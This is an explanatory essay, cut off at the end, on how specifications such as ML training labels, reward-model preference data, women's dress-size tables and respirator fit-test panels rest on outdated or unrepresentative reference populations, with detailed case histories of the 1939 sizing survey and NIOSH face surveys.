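# Outdated reference populations in the specifications of learned systems

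## What a reference population is and how a learned system comes to contain one

American women's dress sizes come from a survey of mostly young, white women taken around 1940. Most regular ranges in shops stop at size 16. Diehm (2026) compared government waist measurements from 2021–2023 with the clothing industry's current size table and found that the median woman over 20 was a size 18, which leaves more than half of adult women outside those ranges.

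A *specification* is whatever fixes what counts as correct or good for a product or system, such as a size table, a set of labels, a cut-off or a written rule. Its *reference population* is the people whose measurements, outcomes or judgements went into it. The *served population* is the people who use the product or system now, or on whom others use it. A system that learns also has a *target*, the quantity that training teaches it to predict or maximise. Designers seldom write down their assumption that the served population still resembles the reference population. When it no longer does, they are working from an *outdated population assumption*. This can happen with anything people design from records of other people, including computer systems that learn from such records. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a similar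 pair of terms, "development population" and "use population". "Reference population" is a little wider because it includes the people behind a cut-off or a rule, who may not appear in the developers' own data.

### Learning from labelled records

Developers who train a model on labels start with a file of records. Each record describes one case and carries a label, which is the answer they want the model to give. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It produces a guess for each record, a second formula measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the average error, repeating the process many thousands of times. Because the average is taken over the records in the file, the people who make up most of the file have most of the influence on the result, and people missing from it have none. Suresh and Guttag note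 that even when a sample matches the population's proportions, a model will probably be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population, because it has few examples of that group to learn from.

VeriOsteo OP, a medical program from Taiwan, shows how one model can contain several populations. It predicts bone density from ordinary chest X-rays, so that doctors can find osteoporosis in people who came in for something else. Of the patients whose X-rays were used to train it, 78% were women. Its labels were T-scores from a dedicated bone scanner. A T-score is the number of standard deviations by which a person's bone density differs from the average of a group of young adults, so each label already contains a reference population. For the neck of the thigh bone, the *Official Positions* of the International Society for Clinical Densitometry (ISCD) give that group as white women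 aged 20 to 29 in NHANES III, an American health survey of 1988–1994. ISCD deliberately recommends a white female reference for men and women of every ethnic group.

The *cut-off* is the value at which a measurement or prediction triggers a different label or action. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis at a T-score of −2.5 or lower, and the bone density that corresponds to that score depends on which young adults made up the reference population. *The effects of the Korean reference value on the prevalence of osteoporosis* compared diagnoses in the same Koreans under the white American reference and under a Korean one. The share with osteoporosis differed by up to 9% in men (at ages 80–89) and 19% in women (at ages 70–79).

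Another population comes from the test set, the records that developers hold back or borrow to check the finished model. Suresh and Guttag describe two common collections of face photographs in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. A program could fail badly on those women with very little effect on its overall score. Developers also often reuse existing data in test sets. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 38.2% reuse data from earlier benchmarks or from human exams.

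Last, a specification may come with a written description of its users, though this can contain very little information. The sales page for ASTM's *Standard Tables of Body Measurements for Adult Female Misses Figure Type*, the size table that opened this section, promises garments that suit the current measurements of "the population of interest" but does not name that population.

It is hard to establish how much a mismatch matters in practice. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Validation of an AI-Based Opportunistic Osteoporosis Risk Stratification Tool*, ran the X-ray program on 2,336 patients of a veterans' hospital, 72% of them men by the paper's count. The program's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease as likelier to have it than a random patient without, was 0.854, against 0.948 in an earlier trial whose patients were mostly women. Tu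 and colleagues think the reversed sex ratio is the likely main cause. That is doubtful, because the AUC among women in the new group was only 0.849, so a different mix of men and women cannot explain most of the drop. The estimate for men also has the wider margin of error, which is odd given that men outnumber women by more than two to one. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis*, found an AUC of 0.95 for an updated version of the program in a health-check group that was 42% male. Those people were much younger (44 on average, against 70) and had no symptoms. The result from the earlier trial clearly failed to carry over to the veterans' hospital, but sex is only one of the ways in which the two sets of patients differed.

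### Learning from preferences

Nothing can supply the right answer to a request for advice or a poem the way a scanner can for an X-ray, so the developers of AI assistants collect *preference data* by having people compare two or more answers to the same request and record which they like better. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Training raises the number for answers that people chose, relative to the ones they rejected. The developers then train the assistant further to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started.

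Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give the idealised result in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(β × reward), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets how strongly the reward counts. The raters' tastes therefore scale the probability of everything the assistant might write, for every user, including users who have nothing in common with the raters. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the raters' choices, but the raters are still a reference population.

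The raters are not the only reference population in a reward model. A reward model starts as a language model trained on a huge body of text, and it keeps some of what it learned there. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, all built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Given a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word, one Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and one Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference persisted when the group trained its own reward models with identical data and settings. A developer who replaced an old panel of raters with a new one would therefore replace only part of what the reward model had inherited.

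### Three faults that look alike

When critics object that a system rests on the wrong people, they may mean one of three things.

The sample may never have matched the intended users. Researchers long used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, to train image recognition. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from Pakistan or India. Whether a sample matches also depends on what its makers meant by "representative". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found several meanings of "representative sample" in use. Two of them conflict, since one requires every group in its true proportion and the other requires enough of every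 group regardless of proportion.

A sample can also match the users at first and stop matching as they change. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data that described Boston well 30 years ago will probably not describe Boston today. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a hospital in a poor district that wealthier people move into. The newcomers have different illnesses, so a diagnostic model trained on the earlier patients performs worse even though no one has changed it. Researchers class this as *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it meets in use. The term also covers mismatches with other causes, such as new record-keeping software in the same hospital.

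Finally, someone may apply a sound specification to a use its makers did not have in mind. Courts have used scores designed to predict future crime to help decide the length of sentences, which Suresh and Guttag compare to prescribing a drug off-label. Applying a system to a new population can do as much damage. Many diabetes models are built from data on 768 women of Pima heritage. The Pima are a Native American people in Arizona with a very high rate of the disease. Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, complain that papers using such data often overlook how rates differ between populations. They give the example of a test that catches 90% of the sick and correctly clears 80% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people of whom 400 are sick, it flags 360 sick and 120 healthy people, so a positive result is right 75% of the time.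 Among 1,000 people of whom 100 are sick, it flags 90 sick and 180 healthy people, so a positive result is right only a third of the time, even though the test still catches 90% of the sick and clears 80% of the healthy.

A repair for one of these faults can be useless for another. In a hypothetical example from Suresh and Guttag, an engineer finds that a smile detector too often misses women's smiles. She adds more photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and gives women lower ratings. He also adds data on more women, but nothing changes because his labels are ratings from biased human assessors, and the new labels have the same bias.

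Strictly speaking, a reference population is outdated only when the users have changed. But old records tend to have other faults as well. Newcomb and Istook, in *Using SizeUSA to Improve Apparel Fit*, point out that the women in the dress-size survey were all white, mostly aged 18 to 30, and volunteers, so they did not represent American women even then. A gap between a reference population and today's users may therefore have existed from the start, and measuring it now does not show how much of it is due to later change.

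### How the date and the sampling notes get lost

Most specifications go through intermediate forms between the people measured and the people served. People turn a survey into a table and the table into a standard, or they turn records into a dataset, then a model, and recently synthetic data made with a model's help. Each step makes the information more convenient to use. The new form works just as well without a note of who was measured and when, so there is little reason to copy the note.

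The surveyors whose measurements were used for dress sizes recorded whom they had measured and where. A table of sizes drawn from their survey is easier to use, and manufacturers can make clothes from it without knowing how the sample was chosen. A committee then adopts the table, adjusts it, and issues it under a new date. ASTM, an American standards body, published its misses' table in 1995 under a designation ending in "95". Newcomb and Istook trace that table to the 1940 data, with some changes to suit industry practice. NIST, the US government's standards institute, likewise wrote that the sizing standards of its day relied on measurements from the late 1930s. Yet Diehm reports that ASTM cited "designer experience" and "market observations" in 1995. Both accounts may be true, in which case a manufacturer would have struggled to tell which numbers described women of 1940 and which came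 from a designer's judgement.

Datasets lose their history faster because files are so easy to copy. The Pima table went into a public repository, and *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine-learning researchers handle data, reports that they have since used it thousands of times as a practice exercise. The survey also warns that altered copies of datasets circulate beyond their curators' control. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard write that a dataset released without a description of whom it represents seems harmless when new, but that an implicit claim that it is representative can develop as others reuse it.

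Some datasets come with no record of the population they describe. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two popular datasets on stroke and diabetes from Kaggle, a website for sharing data and competing to analyse it. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and could not verify that either dataset was authentic. QUT (2026), the Australian university that announced the findings, reports a score of 0 out of 9 on the reporting items for provenance. Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built prediction models on the two datasets, and evidence that three of the models were in clinical use. Researchers can accept a dataset because it is popular, even when its origin is unknown. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) mentions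 a July 2026 preprint whose authors justified training on the stroke data on the grounds that it is "widely adopted".

Training removes the people more thoroughly than any earlier step, because a finished model is a long list of adjusted numbers, with no rows that an inspector could count by age, sex or year. Developers can then use a model to generate synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones. *GAN-Based Novel Approach for Generating Synthetic Medical Tabular Data* began with a version of the Pima table that had 766 records instead of the original 768. Its method reduces the table to 57 summary values, such as the highest and lowest figure in each column, produces 10,000 slightly varied sets of those values, and trains a network on them to generate new patient records. Such a file can carry this year's date even though its patterns come from a few hundred Pima women.

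### What body surveys can and cannot teach

Clothing and equipment makers have had this problem for much longer than software developers, and people in their field eventually took new measurements. The 2003 SizeUSA survey scanned the bodies of roughly 10,000 men and women. Newcomb and Istook ran the scans and the ASTM tables through the same shape-sorting software. Every size in the misses' table had hourglass proportions, but only 8% of the women aged 26 to 55 had that shape. A separate table for women over 55, based on 1993 research, was a better match because most of its subdivisions had the rectangular or "spoon" proportions common at that age. Learned systems are rarely tested this directly, with the same instrument applied to an old specification and to new people.

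The analogy is weaker for assistants. Body measurements have a known error. ISCD expects a technician to repeat a scan of the thigh-bone neck to within 2.5%, so a clinic can treat a difference of more than 6.9% as a real change. Nobody can state such a margin for what people want from an assistant. Preference data records a choice among the answers people were shown. If a second round of data disagreed with the first, the people, the answers or the wording of the question might have changed, and no independent measurement can settle which.

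## The 1939 survey behind American women's dress sizes

### Measuring women for the government

During the American Civil War, the army measured its soldiers for uniforms, and manufacturers later based the first commercial men's sizes on those measurements. Nobody had taken similar measurements of women when factories began to make most of their clothes in the 1920s. According to NIST's *Short History of Ready-Made Clothing*, manufacturers invented their own sizes from inaccurate body data or from none, so two dresses labeled the same size could have very different dimensions. Customers paid for alterations or returned the clothes, and the press put the cost at $10 million a year.

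In 1937, the US Department of Agriculture prepared a survey of women's body measurements. Its Bureau of Home Economics also measured 147,088 boys and girls in 16 states and the District of Columbia between February 1937 and June 1939, and the women's survey was meant to be on a similar scale. At its launch, Time's *No Boondoggling* reported a plan for workers from the Works Progress Administration, a Depression-era jobs programme, to measure 100,000 women, first in New Jersey and then in five other states. Glamourdaze's *100,000 US Women measured for 1940s Dress sizes* (2014), which retells a report of January 1940, describes the workers measuring women in a Newark department store with a 50-page manual.

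*Women's measurements for garment and pattern construction* (O'Brien and Shelton, 1941) reported on only 14,698 women, about a seventh of the number planned. Ruth O'Brien had also helped write the children's report, which called for any American sizing system to be based on large-scale measurements. The National Agricultural Library's *Self-Help Children's Clothing and Standardized Sizing* includes excerpts from that report.

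The survey measured women carefully. *Anthropometry of Women of the U.S. Army–1977* (Laubach, McConville and Churchill, 1977), a handbook for a later army survey, reprints the instructions for all 59 measurements. The workers took four of these over the woman's own foundation garment. To find the waist, the measurer sat in front of the woman, felt both sides at once for the lower edge of the lowest rib, marked each side, and averaged the two heights. She traced the line of an armhole using a string rubbed with carpenter's chalk. If the left and right hip levels differed by more than 4 millimetres, she moved both marks to the average.

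None of this shows who came to be measured. Besides the three faults already mentioned (white women only, mostly young, all volunteers), Newcomb and Istook, citing the 1941 report, complain that the women came from only seven states and the District of Columbia. Laubach and colleagues confirm the sample size ("almost 15,000") and the number of measurements, but otherwise describe only the survey's sponsors and technique. Support for the complaints has to come from other sources, and it is uneven.

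The complaint about age is the best supported. ASTM International published a separate size table for older women, *Standard Tables of Body Measurements for Women Aged 55 and Older* (1995), and according to its introduction, they made up only 2% of the standard database. The complaint about volunteers is also sound, since the 1940 press report calls the women volunteers. How this affected the measurements is less clear. Newcomb and Istook suppose that women who came forward were fairly satisfied with their bodies. Slate's *Clothing Sizes Getting Bigger* (2012) mentions a small payment, which would have attracted women who needed money, whether or not they were satisfied with their bodies.

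According to Slate, the workers measured the women of colour who came, but someone then discarded their measurements. If that is right, the sample was white because of a decision made in the analysis, and choosing better measuring sites would not have fixed it. The seven states were Arkansas, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. None is in New England or the Mountain West. That is slightly more states than in Time's account of the plan, but less than half as many as in the children's survey.

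### The Bureau of Standards reuses the figures

O'Brien and Shelton had published statistics but not a sizing system. The Mail Order Association of America asked the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) for one, probably because its members' customers could not try clothes on. NIST describes the work of 1949–1952 as "a comprehensive study of women's body measurements". Two of the Bureau's mathematicians, Churchill Eisenhart and Lola Deming, helped with it. Staff who were used to the physical sciences attended meetings with the Underwear Institute to discuss "chubby" sizes and whether to provide three hip types for each bust or three bust types for each hip.

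The Bureau reused the 1941 figures, though NIST's description could suggest that it rejected them and measured women afresh. Seamwork's *The Origins of Clothing Sizes* (2016) lists the Bureau's materials as the Agriculture Department's data and studies of soldiers and children. Better evidence comes from Laubach and colleagues, who had looked for every large survey of American women they could compare with their own. In 1977, they called the 1939–1940 survey the only major one of civilian women. The Bureau therefore had no second civilian survey to use for either its first standard or the revision that followed.

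The Bureau sent its proposal to the clothing industry in 1953, and the industry accepted it in 1958 as Commercial Standard CS 215-58. By then the measurements were 18 years old. The standard was a recommendation, though Slate describes it as compulsory for makers of sewing patterns. The big mail-order companies Montgomery Ward and Sears, Roebuck began to label clothes with the new sizes. In September 1971 the National Bureau of Standards published a revision, PS 42-70, titled *Body Measurements for the Sizing of Women's Patterns and Apparel*. Its stated purpose was to make sizing consistent and to let a woman identify her body type and size.

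The Department of Commerce withdrew the standard on 20 January 1983. NIST's *Vanity* gives two reasons it had gone out of date. Americans had become heavier, with the average woman having a thicker waist and fuller hips, and manufacturers had started putting smaller numbers on bigger clothes. According to *Vanity*, only pattern companies kept to the old sizes after 1983. Another page of the same NIST history states that manufacturers still use the standard to make clothes that fit most of today's women. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the first is more specific.

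After the standard was withdrawn, ASTM used both its measurements and "designer experience" for the 1995 misses' table, so both accounts of the table's origin are true. In the introduction to ASTM International's *Standard Table of Body Measurements for Adult Female Misses Figure Type* (1995), the committee writes that the measurements came originally from the PS 42-70 database, and so from O'Brien and Shelton. It says it adjusted them based on what manufacturers and shops were using, "not from new nationwide anthropometric research", and cross-checked them against some military surveys.

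By this time, the published tables disagreed even about the date of the survey. Workers had taken the measurements in 1939 and 1940, but the introduction to the misses' table places O'Brien and Shelton's research in 1941, and the introduction to the older women's table, published the same month, places it in 1942.

### What the 1995 table contains

In all ten sizes in the ASTM International table, the waist is exactly 8 inches smaller than the bust, and the hip is exactly 2½ inches larger than the bust. Height rises by half an inch per size, from 5 feet 3½ inches at size 2 to 5 feet 8 inches at size 20. A woman who gained weight and went up four sizes would therefore also have to be two inches taller to match the table.

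Real women's measurements are less regular. For the older women's table, Reich and Goldsberry measured 6,786 women aged 55 and over from 38 states in 1993. In their misses' sizes, the gap between bust and waist ranges from about 2.9 to 4.7 inches and neither rises nor falls steadily from size to size. The fixed 8-inch gap is probably there to help pattern makers, who can enlarge a pattern by adding the same amount all round.

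The misses' table reflects half a century of smoothing by committees and designers as well as the measurements of women in 1940, so the age of the sample may not explain its figures. A designer's preference for small waists could produce the same figures as a sample of young women. The revised edition, ASTM International's *Standard Tables of Body Measurements for Women Aged 55 and Older* (2001), distinguishes its own research data from "average current apparel industry practices as represented in all other sizing standards". By ASTM's description, then, the misses' table had two reference populations, women and clothing companies.

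### The SizeUSA scans

A new national survey, SizeUSA, came in 2003. It covered 6,310 women and 3,691 men in 13 cities, according to Textile World's *Additional National Sizing Survey Data Released*. The non-profit Textile/Clothing Technology Corporation ran the survey with money from the Department of Commerce and industry, and recorded each body with a white-light scanner instead of tape and chalk.

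Newcomb and Istook call this later survey the first representative sizing study of Americans. It was certainly better than its predecessor, but it shared the fault of including volunteers. While the survey was being prepared, NIST's *Recent Developments* invited interested readers to register, so at least some of the people scanned had volunteered, as the women in Newark had. The survey also covered only thirteen cities, which left out most of the countryside.

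Newcomb and Istook compared three sizing tables with scans of women's bodies. The misses' table used an hourglass shape in every size, but only 8% of the women aged 26 to 55 were hourglasses, and more than 80% were rectangles, "spoons" or inverted triangles. The juniors' table, which ASTM had issued in 2002, a year before the scans, also used an hourglass throughout, but over half of the women aged 18 to 25 were rectangles and only 12.5% were hourglasses. The table for women over 55 was a better match, and it was the only one of the three based on measurements of the people it was for. It still left out the inverted triangle, the second most common shape in that age group.

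FFIT, the program that sorted the shapes, takes six girths (bust, waist, hip, high hip, stomach and abdomen) and assigns each body to one of nine shapes. It is useful here because it classifies a row of a size table the same way it classifies a woman's measurements. If every row falls into one category and only 8% of the women do, the table's proportions are wrong for most of the women, whatever the category is called.

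The program cannot count the women whose clothes don't fit. It ignores height, torso length and posture, so an hourglass woman who is five feet tall may find nothing in the misses' range that fits her, while a loose dress will fit women of several shapes. A woman just outside the hourglass category counts as a mismatch even if a half-inch change at the waist would put her inside it, and Newcomb and Istook do not report how many women were that close to a boundary. The shape names also vary. The company that ran SizeUSA called most of the women in its data pear-shaped, a category FFIT does not have, while FFIT found the rectangle to be the most common shape.

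A more serious gap is that nobody in this comparison ran the measurements of the women of 1940 through the program. If 30% of them had been hourglasses, the 8% of 2003 would be good evidence that bodies had changed, whereas a figure of 10% would mean the table was wrong from the beginning. NIST's history states that the average woman once came "a little closer" to the hourglass but gives no figures. Counting shapes would require each woman's own measurements, and O'Brien and Shelton published statistical summaries. The comparison therefore shows a mismatch in 2003 but not its cause. Experimenters have since used the same scans to train models of body shape, where they can control the population directly.

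### Did anyone use the standards?

A manufacturer might object that the standards were voluntary and few companies followed them, so a dress that fits poorly is the fault of the company that made it, and the 1940 survey is only of historical interest. Newcomb and Istook write that the ASTM tables are not widely used, and that companies that do use them generally make their own changes.

The reply rebuts the popular claim that dresses fit badly today because of whom the government measured in 1940. Nobody has traced the poor fit of garments to the survey. Newcomb and Istook compared size tables with body measurements and did not measure any clothes. A company with its own size chart could make clothes that fit very well or very badly without consulting an ASTM standard.

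But this reply is weaker than it seems. Companies that modify a table still start from it, and in 1995 ASTM wrote in its standard for older women that the PS 42-70 data was still the baseline for the proportions of all adult women in the American sizing system. The committee had also built the 1995 misses' table partly from measurements that manufacturers and shops were already using, so the table is some evidence of what the industry thought a woman looked like, including companies that had never heard of it. Newcomb and Istook report, without a count, that most companies try out new designs on fit models with hourglass figures. Researchers often attribute the standard's low use to its biased and outdated data. If they are right, companies ignored the standard partly because it described the wrong women.

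Critics of PS 42-70 tend to overlook that one of its purposes was consistency, which does not require a current sample. If every company had cut its size 12 to the same measurements, a woman whom those measurements did not fit could still have learned which size came closest and relied on it in every shop. She lost that benefit too when the standard was abandoned.

### A label whose meaning moves

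*Vanity sizing* is the practice of putting a smaller size number on a garment of the same dimensions. Newcomb and Istook say companies do this because women are more likely to buy a dress with a smaller number on it. Each company gains by using slightly smaller numbers than its competitors, so over the decades the same number comes to be used for larger dresses.

The 2001 edition of the older women's standard allows a direct look at the drift. It keeps the numbering of PS 42-70, and it has a table that pairs each of its sizes with the 1995 misses' size of roughly the same proportions. Some of the pairs, in inches, are these:

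| Older women's size (PS 42-70 numbering) | Bust | Waist | Paired misses' size (1995) | Bust | Waist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.45 | 27.22 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| 12 | 34.18 | 29.81 | 6 | 34 | 26 |
| 16 | 37.22 | 32.57 | 10 | 36 | 28 |
| 22 | 42.23 | 39.32 | 16 | 40½ | 32½ |

The size for a woman with a 34-inch bust had dropped from 12 to 6. ASTM describes the shift as "approximately four sizes", although 12 and 6 are three sizes apart, since sizes go up in twos. It advises designers to work from the measurements and disregard the size label.

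At the same bust, the older women's waist is nearly 4 inches larger than the misses' waist. In the last pair, where the bust differs by less than 2 inches, the waist differs by almost 7. Companies cannot correct for this difference in proportions by changing the number on a dress. Vanity sizing may even have hidden the problem, because a customer who gained weight over twenty years could keep buying the same size and conclude that the sizes still suited her.

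The same change in meaning can spoil records that people later use for training. Suppose a retailer trains a program to predict a customer's size from her measurements, using sales records that go back to the 1970s. A size 12 in the early records is a different garment from a size 12 in the late ones, so the program would fit a compromise between them. A check for missing values or impossible numbers would not catch the problem, because every label is still a valid size. The sales file doesn't record the change, so the retailer would have to learn of it from documents such as the ASTM table.

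### Why returned clothes are a poor signal

A company that relies on returns can miss a mismatch between its sizes and its customers. Newcomb and Istook write that returns are often the only information companies have about fit, and that they leave out lost sales and frustrations in the fitting room. Suppose 1,000 women go into a shop, 400 leave because nothing fits, and 600 buy something, of whom 60 return it because of the fit. The company records a return rate of 10%, but 46% of the women had a problem with fit. If it then stopped stocking its largest sizes, the return rate could fall even though more women would leave with nothing.

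Returns include only people who found the product suitable enough to buy. They also miss buyers who pay a tailor to alter the dress or leave it in a wardrobe. Mail order is a partial exception, because customers cannot try a dress on before buying it, so more of the dresses that don't fit are sent back. That may be why the mail-order companies were the ones that went to the Bureau of Standards in the 1940s.

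Survey responses give a very different impression. In a 1999 survey by the consultancy Kurt Salmon Associates, which Newcomb and Istook cite, 62% of American consumers were very dissatisfied with the fit of their clothes. The survey includes people who bought nothing, but it records opinions about everything from sleeve length to vanity sizing, so it can't show how much of the dissatisfaction comes from old measurements.

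### Expiry dates and new measurements

ASTM withdraws a standard if the responsible committee does not update it by the end of the eighth year after its last approval. The misses' table has now gone through this cycle twice, so its renewals can be checked for new measurements.

In 2001 the committee reapproved the 1995 table for the first time, which allowed another eight years before an update was due. The introduction still traced the figures to 1941 and still stated that no new national research had gone into them. Nobody updated the table in time, and ASTM withdrew it in January 2010.

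ASTM substantially revised the standard in 2011. The new edition's introduction lists among its sources the SizeUSA scans of 2003, by then eight years old, along with a 2002 body survey called CAESAR and scans from the company Alvanon. Height no longer rises with size because, as the committee explains, a person who gains weight does not get taller. All sizes from 00 to 20 are now for a woman of 5 feet 5 inches, and there are two body types, "curvy" and "straight", instead of one.

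It is hard to tell how much of the table comes from SizeUSA. The committee also lists "current USA industry" data as a source and gives no weights, so the table could be mostly SizeUSA or mostly what companies were already doing. The one Commerce Department standard in its footnotes is for girls' clothing, which may be a mistake. The committee also notes, without explanation, that the standard height is that of "65 % of average USA population", which cannot be literally true. To verify the proposed measurements, it had Alvanon build a three-dimensional computer figure, which can show whether a set of measurements makes a plausible body but not how many women have that body. The workers of 1940 located the waist at the lowest rib, while the 2011 edition defines it as the smallest horizontal circumference at waist height, so the change in definition could account for part of any difference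 between the two waist measurements.

The second cycle went much like the first. ASTM withdrew the 2011 edition on 11 March 2020 and issued a new one on 1 January 2021, leaving almost ten months without a current misses' table. The public description of the ASTM 2021 edition has the same scope, statement of purpose and two Alvanon figures as its predecessor. The committee may have changed numbers in the table, but the description names no new survey, and nothing else in it suggests that anyone had measured a new sample of women. A buyer who saw "2021" on the cover could easily assume that someone had.

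An eight-year rule requires a committee to meet and vote, but not to check whether the measurements still describe anybody, and in one case it removed a better table than the ones it left in force. According to ASTM International's *Subcommittee D13.55 on Body Measurement for Apparel Sizing*, the standard for women aged 55 and older lapsed in 2010, came back, and lapsed again in 2019. Newcomb and Istook had found that table the closest of the three to the women it was meant for, but none of the subcommittee's 15 active standards covers that age group. The juniors' table, which assumed an hourglass figure in every size, stayed in force until 2024.

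The subcommittee issued a new edition of its terminology in 2025 and has open proposals for plus-size girls and for adult hands. It lists no revision of the misses' table, whose eight-year period runs until the end of 2029.

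## Respirators and cockpits checked against new surveys of bodies

A worker in an ill-fitting respirator may breathe contaminated air without noticing. In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) certifies respirators and tests new models on a *fit-test panel*, traditionally 25 people whose faces span the range of sizes in the workforce. The testers release isoamyl acetate, which smells of bananas, and if a wearer can smell it, the mask has failed on that person. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of the NIOSH Head-and-Face Anthropometric Survey of U.S. Respirator Users* (2007) points out that this method works only if the panel's faces represent those of workers who wear respirators.

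### The Los Alamos grid

In the early 1970s, NIOSH asked the Los Alamos National Laboratory to decide which faces a respirator fit test panel should include. Nobody had surveyed the faces of American workers, so the laboratory used Air Force surveys from 1967 and 1968. *Evaluating the Representativeness of the LANL Respirator Fit Test Panels* (Zhuang, Guan and colleagues, 2004) reports that the surveys covered 2,420 male flyers, about 98% of them white, and 1,905 enlisted women, 91% of them white and 87% under 30. Fewer than 2% of either sex were 45 or older.

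For full-face masks, the laboratory used face length, from the top of the nose to the chin, and face width, across the cheekbones. It set the upper limit at the men's average plus two standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread) and the lower limit at the women's average minus two. Men's faces averaged 120.3 mm long and women's 106.3 mm, both with a standard deviation of 6.1 mm, so the rule gives limits of 94.1 and 132.5 mm. The published limits are 93.5 and 133.5 mm, probably because that range divides into four steps of 10 mm. Widths run from 117.5 to 153.5 mm in four steps of 9 mm.

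The result was a grid of 16 cells. Six of them each contained at most 1.8% of the Air Force sample, so the laboratory dropped them. The other ten contained about 91% of the sample, a share called the *coverage*. The laboratory then divided the panel's 25 places among these ten cells in proportion to the number of Air Force personnel in each. It made a similar panel for half-masks, which cover only the nose and mouth, using face length and lip width.

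### A check on 200 civilians

The Los Alamos team worried that workers' faces might differ from those of Air Force personnel. They measured 200 civilians, found that the results agreed with the Air Force's to within about 2 mm, and concluded that the military data were good enough to use.

All 200 people in the sample were men, and 40% of them were Hispanic. The sample therefore could not show the largest mismatch, which was among women. When NIOSH surveyed workers in 2003, the women's faces averaged 7.1 mm longer and 6 mm wider than those of the Air Force women.

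Even for men, agreement to within 2 mm was not good enough. Suppose face lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.5 mm, and the upper limit is two standard deviations, or 13 mm, above the average. About 2.3% of faces are then too long. If the average rises by 2 mm, which is no more than the usual measurement error, the limit is only 11 mm, or 1.69 standard deviations, above it, and the share of faces that are too long nearly doubles to about 4.5%.

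A change in the spread of a measurement can matter more than a change in its average. Between the Air Force survey and the 2003 survey, the average width of men's faces rose by only 1.2 mm. Zhuang and colleagues judged this to be of no practical importance because they had decided to disregard differences under 2 mm. But the standard deviation rose from 5.2 to 6.9 mm. If face widths follow a bell curve, the change in the average alone would raise the share of men above the width limit from 1.6% to 2.7%, while both changes together would raise it to 7.4%. The actual share in the 2003 survey was about 8%. Comparing averages is therefore a poor way to check a range, since the people at risk of exclusion are at its edges.

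### Audits from 1975 to 2003

Several groups later compared the full-face panel with civilians. Zhuang, Bradtmiller and Shaffer (2007), in *New Respirator Fit Test Panels Representing the Current U.S. Civilian Work Force*, collected the results:

| People measured | Number | Outside the full-face panel |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force personnel, 1967–68 (the panel's own data) | 4,325 | about 9% |
| Employees at Rocky Flats, Colorado, 1975 | 1,467 | 12.6% |
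| Civilians in the CAESAR body survey | 2,391 | 16% |
| Respirator users in the NIOSH survey, 2003 | 3,997 | 15.3% |

The Rocky Flats audit came two years after Los Alamos published the panel, so part of the mismatch must have existed from the start. It may also have grown, since 19.3% of men and 8.4% of women were outside the panel in 2003. At those rates, a workforce that was 91% men would have had about 18% outside the panel, compared with 12.6% at Rocky Flats, which had the same share of men. But one plant in Colorado is weak evidence about the whole country in 1975.

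A later Air Force survey gives better evidence on whether age was the main problem. *Aircrew Sizing Survey 2011* (Choi, Coate and colleagues, 2014) measured 640 male aircrew and found an average face length of 121 mm and an average face width of 142 mm, compared with 120.3 and 142.3 mm in 1967. If Los Alamos had repeated its work with male flyers from 2011, its upper limits would have been only slightly higher. For men, then, using the Air Force as the reference population seems to have been a bigger problem for the panel than the age of the measurements.

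More men than women were outside the panel, even though the women's measurements had changed much more, because the grid runs from small female faces to large male ones. Working women had larger faces than the Air Force women, which put them nearer the middle of the grid, whereas larger male faces went over its upper edge. Adding up the audit's figures for each cell shows that most of the women outside the panel were within the limits for both length and width, but in one of the six cells that Los Alamos had dropped because so few Air Force personnel had, for instance, a short, wide face. About 6 of the 19 percentage points for men also come from these cells, and extending the outer limits would not have helped any of these people.

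The half-mask panel covered the workers much better, although it came from the same Air Force surveys. Only 5.2% of them were outside it, which Zhuang and colleagues considered reasonable. One set of old data can evidently be adequate for one product and inadequate for another, depending on which measurements the designers use.

### Measuring 3,997 workers

NIOSH researchers first tried to reuse existing measurements. *Two New Approaches for Developing Respirator Fit-Test Panels Representative of U.S. Workers* (2002) describes panels built from a 1987–88 Army survey, weighted so that the racial mix matched the 2000 census. Meanwhile, NIOSH had hired the company Anthrotech to measure people who wore respirators.

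The plan was to measure 166 people in each of 24 groups, defined by sex, three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. Equal groups would include enough people from small minorities to show how much their faces varied. Anthrotech recruited people from manufacturing, construction, health care, law enforcement and firefighting, and measured them with calipers and tapes. It measured 2,543 men and 1,454 women, but the groups were very unequal, with 611 white men aged 30–44 and only 24 men under 30 in the "Other" category, which included Asian, Native American, Pacific Island and mixed-race people.

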